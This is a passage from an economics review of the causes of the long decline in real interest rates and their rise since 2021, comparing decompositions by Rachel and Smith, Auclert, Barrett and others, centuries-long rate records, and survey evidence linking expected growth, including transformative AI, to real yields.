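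Rising inequality explains the fall less well, because rates fell almost everywhere while inequality rose more in the United States than in most countries. Rachel and Smith warn that their American figures may overstate the effect worldwide. Barrett and colleagues find that inequality mattered a lot in the United States and was also relevant in India and Japan. The savings of rich Americans may also have lowered interest rates in countries such as Canada and France, since capital can move between countries. That explanation fits the period since about 1990, when national trends in real rates were nearly identical, but fits earlier years less well.

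### Cheaper machines and less public investment

The price of capital goods, such as machines and computers, has fallen by about 30% relative to other goods since the 1980s. A firm would have to buy about 43% more of them to spend as much as before, and most studies find that firms increase their purchases by less than that. Investment spending therefore falls, which reduces the demand for loans. Rachel and Smith estimate that this lowered the real rate by 0.5 percentage points. Governments also cut public investment by about 1% of world GDP between 1980 and 2007, which they think lowered the rate by another 0.2 points. Newer decompositions rarely include these causes, although Rachel includes capital wearing out faster.

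### The saving glut and the demand for safe assets

In 2005, Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, proposed that a "global saving glut" was holding down interest rates in rich countries. After the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, governments in the region built up large reserves of foreign currency to protect themselves against another crisis, and high oil prices gave oil exporters more income than they could spend at home. Before 1998, these countries had roughly balanced trade and income accounts with the rest of the world. Afterwards, they lent the rest of the world an average of about 1% of world GDP each year.

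Rachel and Smith estimate that the savings glut lowered real rates by only about 0.25 percentage points, and Rachel's later model gives the same figure for the advanced economies. Auclert and colleagues estimate 0.72 points for the United States, which received a large share of the money. Barrett and colleagues also find the largest downward effect in the United States, but they find that capital flows raised the natural rate in Japan, which sends its own savings abroad. The glut also began too late to explain the fall in rates in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

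But the size of the flow may understate its effect on government bonds, because reserve managers mostly want assets that are safe and easy to sell. Ricardo Caballero, Emmanuel Farhi and Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas have argued that the world's supply of such assets, mainly US government bonds, has not kept up with demand. Buyers bid up prices and accept lower yields, so the convenience yield rises. In work published in 2017 and 2019, Del Negro and three co-authors concluded that a rising convenience yield on the bonds of all advanced economies was an important cause of the fall in the natural rate.

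Rachel and Smith are sceptical that a shortage of safe assets explains the earlier part of the decline. Governments issued more and more high-quality debt in the decades before 2008, and they estimate that supply grew faster than foreign governments' demand. The case is stronger after the crisis, when several governments lost their top credit ratings and new regulations required banks to hold more safe assets.

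There could be a shortage of safe bonds even though their supply has grown, since private demand could have grown faster. The gap between the returns on safe bonds and other investments is more useful evidence, because it measures how much return investors give up for safety. That gap appears to have widened.

### Why the return on capital held up

More saving, slower growth and ageing should all reduce the return on business investment along with the return on government bonds. When people save more, for example, firms can borrow more and invest in less profitable projects. But Reis found that the return on American capital was roughly flat between 1995 and 2019, a period when the real yield on government bonds fell by 2 to 3 percentage points. The IMF's worldwide measure of the return on capital, which Rachel and Smith use, did fall after the 1990s, but by about a percentage point less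 than the safe rate.

Suppose a firm has $100 worth of machines and earns $10 a year on them after paying for wages and wear. Investors require 10%, so nobody has a reason to expand. Then the return that investors require falls to 8%. Firms should now invest until they earn only $8 per $100. There are three ways in which the measured return could stay at 10%:

- The firm has gained enough power over its prices to collect an extra $2 a year in pure profit. A new competitor could not earn that, so nobody invests more.
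- The firm also owns $25 worth of software, brands and know-how that its accounts leave out. Its true capital is $125, and 8% of that is $10.
- Investors never lowered the return they require from risky businesses. They only lowered what they require from safe bonds.

Farhi and François Gourio found in 2018 that rising market power, more unmeasured intangible capital, and larger risk premiums all mattered in the United States, in addition to higher saving and slower growth. Higher saving alone can't explain the fall in real rates, because it would have lowered the return on capital and produced strong investment, and neither happened. The return on capital also doesn't support the idea that slower growth alone was responsible.

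Economists disagree about how much the risk premium, the gap between safe and risky returns, contributed to the fall. Following earlier research, Rachel assumes that the premium rose from 3 to 4.5 percentage points, and in his model the safe rate falls by about as much, 1.6 points. Rachel and Smith use a one-point increase and get a fall of 0.7 points, because a lower safe rate also discourages saving, which limits the fall. Auclert and colleagues find in their data that the premium declined slightly, which would have raised the safe rate by 0.09 points. The two newest studies differ about the direction of the effect only for this cause. Much of Rachel's estimate comes directly from the premium he assumes, so it can't show who is right.

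Market power pushes interest rates both down and up. Firms that charge more than their costs invest less, which lowers rates. But their shares, which are claims on future profits, also give savers something to buy besides bonds, which raises rates. The second effect is larger in the long run in both of the newest models, so market power raises rates on net, by 1.05 percentage points in Rachel's model and 0.97 in Auclert and colleagues'. In Rachel's model, the value of these future profits grows from 1.1 to 2.7 years of GDP, which accounts for more than half of the increase in total wealth.

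### Falling default risk

The gap between safe and risky returns would also widen if investors came to see government bonds as safer. Max Miller, James Paron and Jessica Wachter proposed this explanation in 2025. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a blog post by Paron and two co-authors, sets out the reasoning. A government bond is a claim on future primary surpluses, the amounts by which tax revenue exceeds non-interest spending. Lenders who doubt that the surpluses will come ask for a higher yield. If they see a 2% chance each year of losing 30% of their money, they need about 0.6 percentage points of extra yield to cover the expected loss, and more if the loss would come at a bad time. When the doubt fades, the yield falls, even if growth, saving and the return on capital stay the same.

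The explanation fits the behaviour of returns on capital better than ageing does, but it seems to clash with the growth of government debt, since a government that owes more should look less safe. In a blog post, Paron and his co-authors calculate from official projections that the US government's surpluses over the next thirty years have a present value of minus $12.5 trillion. The $32.1 trillion that investors pay for its debt therefore depends entirely on what happens after 2055.

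Supporters can reply that governments also default through inflation, by repaying in money that buys less. Lenders in 1980 had just been through a decade of that, and central banks have since become much more credible. This is a good explanation for falling nominal yields, and for falling real yields when economists calculate them by subtracting expected inflation. It doesn't explain falling yields on inflation-indexed bonds, which protect the buyer from this loss. Rachel and Smith's world real rate comes from the yields of indexed bonds in the large rich countries from 1985 onwards, and it fell by several points too. For those bonds, the theory works only if the risk of outright default fell, which is harder to believe of countries whose debts were growing.

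### Monetary policy

Central banks set short-term rates, so they might be responsible for the whole decline. Sebastian Hillenbrand found that the entire fall in long-term Treasury yields since 1980 took place in short windows around the Fed's policy meetings. Movements on other days cancelled out over time. This pattern is odd if ageing or inequality lowered the natural rate, because investors could have learned about those trends on any day.

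Rachel and Smith give the standard argument that central banks did not cause the fall in real rates. If policy had kept rates below their natural level for thirty years, demand would have boomed and inflation would have risen. Instead, inflation stayed low, and growth after 2008 was disappointing despite very low policy rates. On this view, central banks were following the natural rate down, and refusing to do so would have caused unemployment and even lower inflation.

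Both findings can be true. Fed officials study the economy full-time, and investors may have used the meetings to learn what officials thought about the long run. In that case, ageing and the other factors lowered the natural rate, and investors learned this from the Fed's decisions. But the timing of yield changes can't show whether the Fed was right, because investors would have reacted the same way to a mistaken view. Some economists, including Claudio Borio of the Bank for International Settlements, argue from longer historical records that monetary policy affects real rates for much longer than standard models allow.

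### Public debt pushed the other way

Government borrowing should have raised interest rates, because investors need a higher return to hold more debt. Debt in the advanced economies rose from 28% of GDP in 1970 to 82%. In Rachel's model of the 1970 economy, a one-point rise in the rate makes households want about 12% more wealth and reduces what firms and governments issue by about 13%, so together these responses close a gap of about 25%. Total wealth was then 3.2 years of GDP, so extra debt worth 50% of GDP adds about 16% to it. The rate therefore has to rise by 16 ÷ 25, or about 0.6 points, to bring supply and demand back into balance.

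In Rachel's full model, debt has a larger effect, raising rates by 1.45 points, partly because taxes change along with it. Public pensions and taxes add another 1.30 points, since people who expect a state pension save less for themselves. Auclert and colleagues estimate much smaller effects for the United States, 0.44 and 0.22 points. Japan is the extreme case, with debt increasing by more than 200% of GDP. Barrett and colleagues find that this raised Japan's natural rate by more than slower productivity growth lowered it.

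NBER's *Secular Stagnation and the Decline in Real Interest Rates* (2019), a summary of research by Rachel and the former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers, reports that the neutral rate in the advanced economies fell by about 3 percentage points after the 1970s, and would have fallen much further if governments had not borrowed more and expanded social insurance. Private forces must therefore have pushed the rate down by considerably more than 3 points.

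Debt seems to have less effect on rates than it used to. In Rachel's 2050 economy, wealth is 6.2 years of GDP, and a one-point change in the rate moves one side of the market by about 21% and the other by about 19%. The same extra debt of 50% of GDP is only 8% of wealth in that economy, so it raises the rate by 0.2 points instead of 0.63 in the calculation.

### Adding up the shares

The table compares the main accounting exercises. Figures are in percentage points, and a minus sign means the cause lowered the rate. Auclert compiled the last two columns for his comment on Rachel's paper. He read Rachel's numbers off a chart, so those numbers are approximate. Barrett and colleagues present their results by country, and the table describes those results in words.

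| | Rachel and Smith | Barrett and colleagues | Auclert and colleagues | Rachel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where and when | World, 1980s–2015 | Eight large economies, late 1970s–late 2010s | United States, 1965–2024 | Advanced economies, 1970–2050 |
| **Total change** | **−4.5** | **Little over −2 in most advanced economies** | **−2.47** | **−5.3** |
| Slower growth | −1.0 | Down in all the advanced economies | −1.03 | −2.15 |
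| Demographics | −0.9 | Down in all eight | −1.10 | −2.75 |
| Inequality | −0.45 | Large in the United States | −0.92 | Left out |
| Saving glut | −0.25 | Down in the United States, up in Japan | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| Gap between safe and risky returns | −0.7 | Left out | +0.09 | −1.60 |
| Cheaper capital goods | −0.5 | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Lower public investment | −0.2 | Left out | Left out | Left out |
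| Government debt | Left out | Up, most in Japan | +0.44 | +1.45 |
| Market power | Left out | Mixed | +0.97 | +1.05 |
| Public pensions and taxes | Left out | Mixed | +0.22 | +1.30 |
| Interactions | None | Not shown | None | −2.00 |

Rachel and Smith's result is the most quoted because their causes add up to 4 points of the 4.5-point fall. But their list leaves out government debt, pensions and market power. If Auclert and colleagues' estimates are roughly right for the whole world, these three together raised the rate by about 1.6 points. Adding them to Rachel and Smith's list would leave only 2.4 of the 4.5 points explained.

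Combining the lists, however, explains more than the whole fall. Auclert and colleagues' four downward forces add up to 3.8 points. Adding the three causes that only Rachel and Smith count as lowering the rate (the wider gap, cheaper capital goods and lower public investment) brings the total to 5.2. Subtracting the 1.6 points of upward pressure leaves a fall of about 3.5 points, but the rate fell by 2.5.

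Estimates from different studies can add up to more than the actual fall in real rates because each study tries to explain the same fall with its own list of causes. Models of interest rates depend on numbers that are hard to observe, such as how patient people are or how strongly saving responds to the rate. Economists choose these numbers so that the model matches some known facts, and they tend to trust a version that produces about the right decline. A model with four causes can produce that decline if each has a larger effect than it would in a model with eight. A study of ageing doesn't show how much of the fall to leave for inequality. Barrett and colleagues put many causes in a single model to avoid this double counting, but that only works for the causes the model includes.

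Some of the causes are also the same event under different names. Rachel and Smith count slower workforce growth as part of slower economic growth, while Rachel counts it as demographics. The Chinese central bank's purchases of Treasuries are part of both the saving glut and the demand for safe assets. A rising convenience yield and a falling risk of default both widen the gap between the returns on government bonds and other investments, so a model that takes this gap as given could attribute the fall in rates to either.

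Rachel measures what each change would have done on its own. These separate effects don't add up to the combined effect, and the interaction row in his column is the gap between them. It is nearly as large as any single cause. It probably arises partly because debt and pensions raise the rate less in a world with low growth and a great deal of wealth than they would have in 1970. Auclert is wary of the interaction row because a simpler method can't confirm it and it accounts for most of the difference between the two totals.

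Even within one study, the results depend heavily on the unobserved numbers. Rachel and Smith took the responsiveness of saving from ten older papers, whose estimates ran from 0 to 1.8, and used the average of 0.5. When they varied the responsiveness of both saving and investment, the part of the fall they attributed to shifts in saving and investment ranged from 2.0 to 4.2 points, around a central estimate of 3. They attribute another point to slower growth, so their account explains between two-thirds of the decline and rather more than all of it. That range seems too wide to support their description of the total as broadly robust.

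The estimates of the fall that models are judged against also vary. Platzer and Peruffo's model accounts for a fall of 2.2 percentage points between 1975 and 2015 in its 2022 version, and 4.3 points between 1965 and 2015 in its 2023 version. They correctly describe both results as within the range of empirical estimates. Barrett and colleagues were similarly reassured that their model gave about the same decline as the Holston–Laubach–Williams method. But the 90% band around that method's American estimate for the late 2010s ran from zero to about 3%, so a great many models would have passed the same test.

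Looking at wealth as well as the rate makes it easier to tell the possible causes apart. If weak investment had been the main cause of the fall in rates, the ratio of household wealth to income would have fallen, but it has nearly doubled since 1970. Rachel concludes from this that the desire to hold wealth grew much more than the supply of assets, as do Auclert and colleagues. In Rachel's model, longer retirements explain most of the increase in wealth, while a larger gap between safe and risky returns lowers the safe rate and leaves total wealth almost unchanged.

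People's expectations also matter. Rachel ran his model on the same causes under three assumptions. The natural rate in 2025 would be 1.2% if people in 1970 had foreseen everything that was coming, 1.5% if the economy adjusted fully to each year's conditions at once, and 0.6% if people were repeatedly surprised, which he considers the most realistic assumption. Most of the difference between 0.6% and 1.2% comes from market power, because an unexpected rise in profit margins lowers the rate for some years before raising it.

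## Do the explanations hold over longer periods and in other countries?

The accounting exercises in the previous section mostly take the size of each effect from a model and calculate how much of the recent fall in real rates that effect could have produced. They don't test whether real rates moved with growth or ageing at other times. Several groups of economists have tested this with records that start in 1890, 1870 and 1311. In most of these records, growth is a poor guide to real rates and ageing is a somewhat better one. Chow and colleagues argue that the long records measure real rates badly. Using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of forecasters instead, they find a positive link between real rates and growth.

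### Why forty years are too few

Between 1980 and 2020, real rates fell, growth slowed, populations aged, and the number of mobile phones rose. Any series that moves fairly steadily in one direction will correlate with real rates over that period, whether or not it affects them. Suppose the real rate falls by 0.1 points a year, with random variation of about half a point around that trend, and an unrelated series falls equally steadily. Over forty years, their correlation will typically be about 0.84. A standard significance test treats each year as separate evidence, so it would put the chance of a correlation this strong between unrelated series at far below one in a million.

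But the years are not separate pieces of evidence, because ageing and trend growth play out over decades. The natural test compares one thirty-year period with another, and forty years contain only one and a third such periods. Economists can average the data over all eleven thirty-year windows, but neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 years, so the eleven averages contain little more information than one.

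National trends in real rates have been so similar since about 1990 that data from eighteen countries over that period provide little more evidence than data from one. Going further back in time adds new evidence, but the older data are worse, and rates may have behaved differently in periods such as the world wars.

### Records since the 19th century

James Hamilton, Ethan Harris, Jan Hatzius and Kenneth West tested the link between growth and the real interest rate in 2016. They combined several short-term American interest rates into one annual series starting in the late 19th century, and also used quarterly data from the 1940s. Growth and the real rate moved together in some periods but not in others, and the real rate did not tend to return to a fixed average. According to Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2024), in *Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates, 1311–2022*, the only systematic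 relationship Hamilton's team found was that the gap between American and world real rates stayed stable over time, even though the rates themselves wandered. That fits the idea that the main causes are international, but it doesn't identify them.

*Why So Low for So Long?* (2017), by Claudio Borio and three co-authors, compares short-term and long-term real rates in 19 countries since 1870 with the usual causes of saving and investment, including growth and demography. Some of the expected relationships held in some periods, particularly the last thirty years, but not over the full sample. Lasting shifts in real rates coincided with changes in monetary regime, such as the move away from the gold standard.

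The evidence on monetary regimes also comes from a small sample, because 150 years of data contain only a handful of regimes. Economists who lack surveys of expected inflation have to estimate it from past inflation. A new regime changes how inflation behaves, so these estimates are likely to be wrong just after the change, and the error can look like a shift in the real rate.

Lunsford and West (2019), in *Some Evidence on Secular Drivers of US Safe Real Rates*, compared the American real rate with more than 30 possible causes, for 1890–2016 and separately for 1950–2016. For the nominal rate they used short-term loans, mainly three-month Treasury bills from 1934 onwards. They subtracted expected inflation, which they forecast using the previous twenty years, except before 1914, when they assumed people expected no inflation. Then they removed short-run movements by averaging over ten years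 or using a statistical filter. The table gives the main results.

| Possible cause | Direction predicted by theory | 1890–2016 | 1950–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in GDP per person | Raises the rate | No clear link | As predicted |
| Productivity growth | Raises the rate | Opposite | Opposite |
| Growth in hours worked | Raises the rate | As predicted | As predicted |
| Share of population aged 40–64 | Lowers the rate | As predicted | As predicted |
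| Government deficits and debt | Raise the rate | Not as predicted | Not as predicted |
| Gap between risky corporate and Treasury yields | Lowers the rate | Not as predicted | As predicted |
| Inflation and money growth | Lower the rate | As predicted | Not as predicted |

The result for productivity is the hardest to reconcile with the decompositions, which count slower productivity growth among the main causes of the fall in real rates. Lunsford and West estimated the correlation between productivity growth and the real rate in three ways for each of two periods, and all six estimates were negative. From the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s, for example, productivity growth picked up while the real rate fell.

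The history of the United States therefore doesn't support the large role that some models assign to productivity. But it doesn't show that faster productivity growth lowers interest rates either. Productivity grew quickly during the Great Depression and the Second World War, when real rates were very low for other reasons. Saving also depends on the growth people expect, which may have been quite different from the growth they got. Few households in the 1930s can have foreseen that decade's productivity gains and saved less because of them.

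Demographic explanations hold up better. Real rates tended to be low when many people were in the high-saving years between 40 and 64, and this held both from 1930 to 1970 and after the mid-1980s. Of 33 estimated correlations with demographic variables, 29 had the predicted sign, and about half of those were statistically significant. The link with hours worked also fits the overlapping-generations model.

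The standard for "significant" is low here. The data cover 127 years but contain only 12 separate ten-year periods, and only six since 1950. With 12 independent observations, a correlation has to be at least about 0.58 to pass the usual 5% test, and with six, at least about 0.81. Lunsford and West therefore used 68% confidence intervals, a standard that up to a third of unrelated variables would meet. The demographic results are better than chance would produce, but the 33 estimates are not 33 independent tests, since many of them measure the same ageing in slightly different ways.

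In the previous section's models, rising government debt was the main reason that real rates did not fall further. In the table, however, higher debt goes with lower real rates. American debt reached a peak in the Second World War, when the authorities were keeping interest rates low. With so few separate periods in the data, this could again be largely the result of one episode.

### Seven centuries of long-term rates

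Long-term government debt is much older than short-term debt. Venice began issuing perpetual bonds in 1262, whereas the US Treasury first auctioned a bill in 1929. Rogoff and colleagues therefore study long-term rates, using a dataset that Schmelzing assembled from archives and published sources. It covers eight countries, which on average account for over 80% of advanced-economy output, and loans with an average maturity of just over ten years. Schmelzing left out 339 loans that rulers forced on their lenders. In 1361, for instance, the Holy Roman Emperor ordered German cities to lend him money at 0%, a rate that does not show what willing lenders would have charged.

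To get real rates, they subtract a weighted average of inflation over the previous seven years. The latest year gets a weight of 33%, and each earlier year gets about 30% less weight than the year after it.

Researchers use such a long record partly to find out whether real rates return to a trend or follow a random walk. A random walk with a typical yearly change of one point would typically end up about 6 points from its starting value after forty years, and about 26 points after seven hundred. A rate that keeps returning to a trend stays close to it. A fall of five points in forty years fits both descriptions, so most earlier studies could not rule out a random walk. Rogoff and colleagues couldn't rule it out either in any of 16 variations of their tests on American rates for 1892–1970 and 1901–50.

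In the full sample, real rates have fallen by about 1.7 percentage points per century since the 1300s. They return to that trend quickly, with deviations typically shrinking by half in one to three years. The result also holds without the first two centuries, where the data are weakest, and in a separate British dataset that starts in 1703. In *Rethinking Short-Term Real Interest Rates and Term Spreads Using Very Long-Run Data*, Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing report similar findings for short-term rates.

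Part of this speed may come from how they measure expected inflation. Suppose a bad harvest raises prices by 12% in one year, but lenders expect no further inflation and leave nominal rates unchanged. The formula raises expected inflation by 4 points the next year, 2.8 the year after, and 1.9 the year after that. The measured real rate drops by 4 points and then recovers with a half-life of about two years, although the true real rate never moved. Rogoff and colleagues tried two other measures of expected inflation and still found that rates return to a trend, which supports the trend more than the exact half-life.

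Rogoff and colleagues then compared real rates with historians' reconstructions of output and population. Over most of the seven centuries, real rates fell while growth in output and population rose. A simple Euler equation predicts the reverse. They conclude that productivity and demography are unlikely to be the main reasons for the recent fall in rates. They suggest other causes, including more liquid bond markets, a falling risk of default, and changes in patience as the world became richer.

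Chow and colleagues think the old bond yields contain too much default risk for such a comparison. For example, Schmelzing's series rises sharply during the Napoleonic Wars, and they suspect this was because lenders feared they wouldn't be repaid. They think a gradual fall in that risk may explain much of the long decline.

Both sides, then, regard safer government debt as a likely cause of the long decline in real rates, which limits what the seven-century comparison can reveal about growth. Real rates fell by 1.7 points per century, or about 12 points in total. Growth in the rich countries rose by perhaps two points over the same period, which would have raised real rates by about two points if each point of growth adds one point to the rate. A 14-point fall in the premium for default and illiquidity would have offset that increase and still produced the 12-point decline. The negative correlation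 shows that growth was not the dominant force over seven centuries, but growth could still have an effect of the usual size.

The failure of demography is also weaker evidence against the ageing explanation than it looks, because that explanation depends on people saving for twenty years of retirement, which hardly anyone in 1500 expected. Most people also held no government bonds. Lunsford and West's record starts only in 1890, but retirement became common during the period it covers, so it is the fairer test of that mechanism.

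It is harder to explain why the downward trend disappears in recent data. NBER's *The Real Interest Rate Decline in Long Historical Perspective*, which summarises the 2022 draft, gives a trend of about 1.6 basis points a year but notes that it does not appear in the last 150 years. At that pace, real rates should have fallen by 2.4 percentage points over those years. If falling default risk caused the trend, it may have stopped because the leading countries' debts were already fairly safe by the late 19th century, which left much less room for the risk to fall.

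### Inflation-linked bonds and growth forecasts

Chow and colleagues avoid estimating expected inflation from past inflation. They point out that in September 2023, American inflation over the previous year was 3.7%. A simple statistical model would have projected about the same for the year ahead, but professional forecasters expected 2.7%. A real rate calculated with the model would have been a percentage point too low.

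They use two other measures instead. The first is the yield on inflation-linked bonds, which they have for 14 countries. The second is the ten-year nominal yield minus the ten-year inflation forecast that Consensus Economics collects from professional forecasters. That survey covers 89 countries over about thirty years and also asks for forecasts of growth in GDP and consumption. They therefore compare the real rate over the next ten years with the growth people expect over the same ten years, which is much closer to what the Euler equation describes than a comparison with past growth.

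The table shows how many points the real rate changes for each extra point of expected growth. The figures come from the November 2023 draft.

| What they compare | Inflation-linked yield, GDP growth | Inflation-linked yield, consumption growth | Nominal yield minus forecast inflation, GDP growth | Nominal yield minus forecast inflation, consumption growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
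| Changes from one survey to the next | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Changes over two years | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Changes over five years | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

All 16 coefficients are positive, and 15 are significant at the 5% level. Chow and colleagues trust the changes more than the levels, because a country's level of default risk is hard to measure and mostly cancels out in the changes. The 12 coefficients on changes average 0.53. If expected growth were the only thing that varied, this would imply an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of about 1.9, which is higher than most estimates from household studies.

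If real rates fall by 0.53 points for each one-point fall in growth, slower growth can explain only a modest part of their decline since the 1980s. The one-point fall in forecast growth per person since the early 1990s would have lowered real rates by about half a point, which is half of what Rachel and Smith attribute to slower growth.

Growth forecasts also explain little of the variation in real rates. They account for 1% to 10% of the variation in changes in real rates and 21% to 27% of the variation in levels of inflation-linked yields. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that much else must be moving real rates.

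Chow and colleagues also plot real yields against the growth that followed in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. In all four countries, higher ten-year yields came before faster growth, and the American and British plots show the same at 15 and 20 years. The samples are again small. The American yields start in 1999 and the growth data end in 2022, so only four year-ends have twenty years of growth after them, and the first and last of those twenty-year periods share 17 years. The British yields go back to the mid-1980s, but that still gives fewer than two separate twenty-year periods. Yields and growth also both drifted down for most of the period. Chow and colleagues mention the overlap and call the evidence merely correlational.

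The regressions on surveys have many more observations, up to 2,036, but far fewer than that are independent, because countries' real rates move together, and so do their growth forecasts. The draft corrects its standard errors for the correlation of each country's data with its own recent past, but it describes no correction for correlation between countries, so the margins of error are probably too narrow.

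The size of the coefficients is uncertain for other reasons as well:

- Forecasters may misjudge or misreport what investors expect about growth. Such errors usually pull a coefficient towards zero, so the true effect could be larger than 0.53.
- Forecasters who become gloomier about growth may also expect more inflation. That lowers the calculated real rate just as expected growth falls, which makes the link look stronger than it is. Only the two columns that rely on forecast inflation have this problem.
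- The deduction for default risk seems too large. Chow and colleagues start from the price of insurance against a government's default and assume that lenders recover 60% of their money. If the insurance costs 1% a year, the yearly probability of default comes to more than 2%, and they subtract that whole probability from the yield. But a lender who recovers 60% should expect to lose only about 1% a year. When a country gets into trouble, growth forecasts fall and default risk rises, so an excessive deduction exaggerates the link. They report that the link remains significant if they subtract only the price of the insurance.

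A third factor could still be moving both growth forecasts and interest rates. To test for this, Chow and colleagues planned to use patents, which economists have valued by how much the owner's share price rises when the patent is granted. An unusually valuable batch of patents should raise expected growth for reasons that have little to do with monetary policy or ageing, so if real rates rise afterwards, higher expected growth is the likely cause. The introduction to the November 2023 draft lists this test among its evidence, but the section is marked "In progress" and contains no coefficient. The abstract of the December 2024 version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, states that higher growth expectations cause higher real rates, "contrary to other recent findings", and mentions cross-country data but not patents. The survey regressions alone are not enough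 to show causation.

### Ordinary growth and extraordinary growth

The two groups of studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things. Lunsford and West compare short-term rates with actual growth in the same decade. Rogoff and colleagues compare trends over centuries. Chow and colleagues ask whether the ten-year real rate rises when forecasters raise their ten-year growth forecasts. A one-point revision to those forecasts could easily move the rate by half a point, even if other forces had larger effects in most decades and in every century.

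The surveys are better evidence on whether growth expectations affect real rates at all, because they record expectations directly and the bonds have the right maturity. The long records are a useful check on claims that growth was the main cause of past movements in real rates.

Neither kind of study includes growth close to what people have in mind when they use real rates to forecast transformative AI. Forecasts for ten years ahead change slowly, and Chow and colleagues also removed every case where expected GDP growth changed by more than half a percentage point between two surveys, to avoid distortion from crises. They report that the coefficients keep the same signs when those cases are included, but a jump from 2.5% growth to 30% is 55 times the largest change in the sample they used.

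If the link between growth and real rates stayed proportional at such high growth, 27.5 extra points of growth would add about 15 points to the real rate at the average coefficient, and about 5 points at the lowest one in the table. Even 5 points is more than real rates have fallen since the 1980s. Halperin relies on this difference in scale in an interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He thinks 5% growth would be hard to detect from interest rates, but growth of 10% or more would raise them a great deal.

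His first point follows from the regressions. An extra 2.5 points of growth would add about 1.3 points to the real rate, and real yields have moved by more than that since 2021 alone. His second point is plausible but comes from the theory. The regressions show that the effect has the right sign for small changes. They can't show whether the real rate would still rise by half a point per point of growth if consumption doubled every three years. The effect could be weaker because the gains go to a few people, or stronger because investors pay more attention.

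### Starting in the 1980s

Nearly all accounts of falling real rates start between the 1960s and the 1980s. In Lunsford and West's series, the trend in the American real rate fell until the mid-1940s, rose until around 1980 and then fell again, so an account that starts in 1980 measures the decline from a peak. A cause that explains the decline after 1980 should also help to explain the rise before it, but most decompositions are not tested against that earlier rise.

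Rogoff and colleagues looked for structural breaks, which are dates when the average or the trend of a series changes permanently. The clearest breaks came with the Black Death in the 14th century and in 1557, when three of Europe's largest sovereign borrowers defaulted at about the same time. The evidence for a break in 1981 was weaker, but they did not dismiss it. If 1981 was not a break, the early 1980s were a temporary peak, as Barrett and colleagues also suspect, and part of the later fall was a return to normal.

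It is hard to say how much of the fall in real rates came from the end of the 1980s peak. The seven-century trend would have lowered rates by about 0.7 points in forty years, which leaves 3.8 points of Rachel and Smith's 4.5-point fall to explain. The end of the peak can't account for all of that if deviations from trend really have a half-life of one to three years. A rate that was 4 points above trend in 1983 would have been at most 0.4 points above it in 1993, but real rates kept falling for nearly thirty more years. Ageing, inequality and demand for safe assets all remain candidates for the rest of the fall. The long record mainly reduces how much they have to explain.

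It also casts doubt on whether the low rates after 2008 were permanent. Every earlier period of unusually low real rates ended, and in a VoxEU column the same three economists argued that the fall after the financial crisis was probably more cyclical than structural. They expected rates to climb back to the trend and then resume a slow decline. Real yields have since risen a great deal, as they predicted. But the low rates lasted more than a decade, several times the half-life they estimated, so either new shocks kept arriving or real rates return to their trend more slowly than the seven-century record suggests.

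## Why have real rates risen since 2021?

Economists built most of the models in the earlier sections to explain a fall in real rates. Most of the rise since 2021 came after that work, so it is a fairer test of the explanations than how well they fit the decline.

### What economists expected

Before the rise, most specialists expected low rates to last. In 2017 Rachel and Smith thought the world's neutral real rate might settle at about 1% or slightly lower. In 2019 Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, argued that US interest rates had usually been below the growth rate and would probably stay there, so public debt might cost little.

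By early 2023 the ten-year real yield had climbed from about −1% to about 1.4%. Blanchard expected rates to drop back once central banks had beaten inflation, because ageing and the other causes of the earlier decline were still there. Lawrence Summers, who had popularised the idea of secular stagnation, a long spell of weak private demand and very low rates, now thought it was over, partly because governments would borrow more. Barrett and colleagues agreed with Blanchard in the IMF's April 2023 chapter that real rates would return towards their pre-pandemic levels. In a March 2024 review, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) thought the natural rate might have risen, but found the estimates too uncertain for central banks to rely on.

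Investors had also forecast low real rates. In August 2021 the ten-year real yield was −1.07% and the thirty-year was −0.31%. Thirty years at −0.31% add up to −9.3%, and the first ten years account for −10.7%, so buyers were accepting a total of about 1.4% for the next twenty years, or less than 0.1% a year. The table repeats this calculation for later months, using monthly averages from FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database, in *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* and *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*. The ten-year figure for May 2026 comes from the database's archive, in ALFRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*.

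| Month | Ten-year real yield (%) | Thirty-year real yield (%) | Implied rate for years 11 to 30 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.7 |
| August 2021 | −1.07 | −0.31 | 0.1 |
| October 2022 | 1.59 | 1.71 | 1.8 |
| October 2023 | 2.41 | 2.48 | 2.5 |
| September 2024 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.1 |
| May 2026 | 2.04 | 2.73 | 3.1 |

The ten-year yield then rose every month, reaching 2.78% in October 2026 (FRED). On 2 December it was 2.91% (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026), just above the 2.89% of November 2008, when a large liquidity premium inflated the yield. The thirty-year real yield was about 3% in August.

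People who bought long-term bonds in 2021 did badly. A bond that would pay $100 of 2021 purchasing power in thirty years, with no interest before then, cost about $110 that August. By May 2026 it was worth about $51 in 2021 dollars.

The last column of the table is the hardest part to reconcile with Blanchard's forecast, because the implied rate for the distant years rose by three percentage points, about as much as the ten-year yield. If investors had seen the rise as temporary tightening by central banks, they would have raised their required return for the next few years but not for the 2040s. Summers has been right about bond yields so far. But Blanchard could reply that the Holston–Laubach–Williams estimate of the natural rate was still a little under 1% at the end of 2025, and that yields rose because investors want more compensation for holding long bonds.

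Ageing, inequality and slow trend growth can't account for the 3.5-point rise in real rates in the 26 months to October 2023, because none of them reversed that quickly. The remaining explanations involve central banks, public debt and, more recently, AI.

### Real yields and expected inflation in 2026

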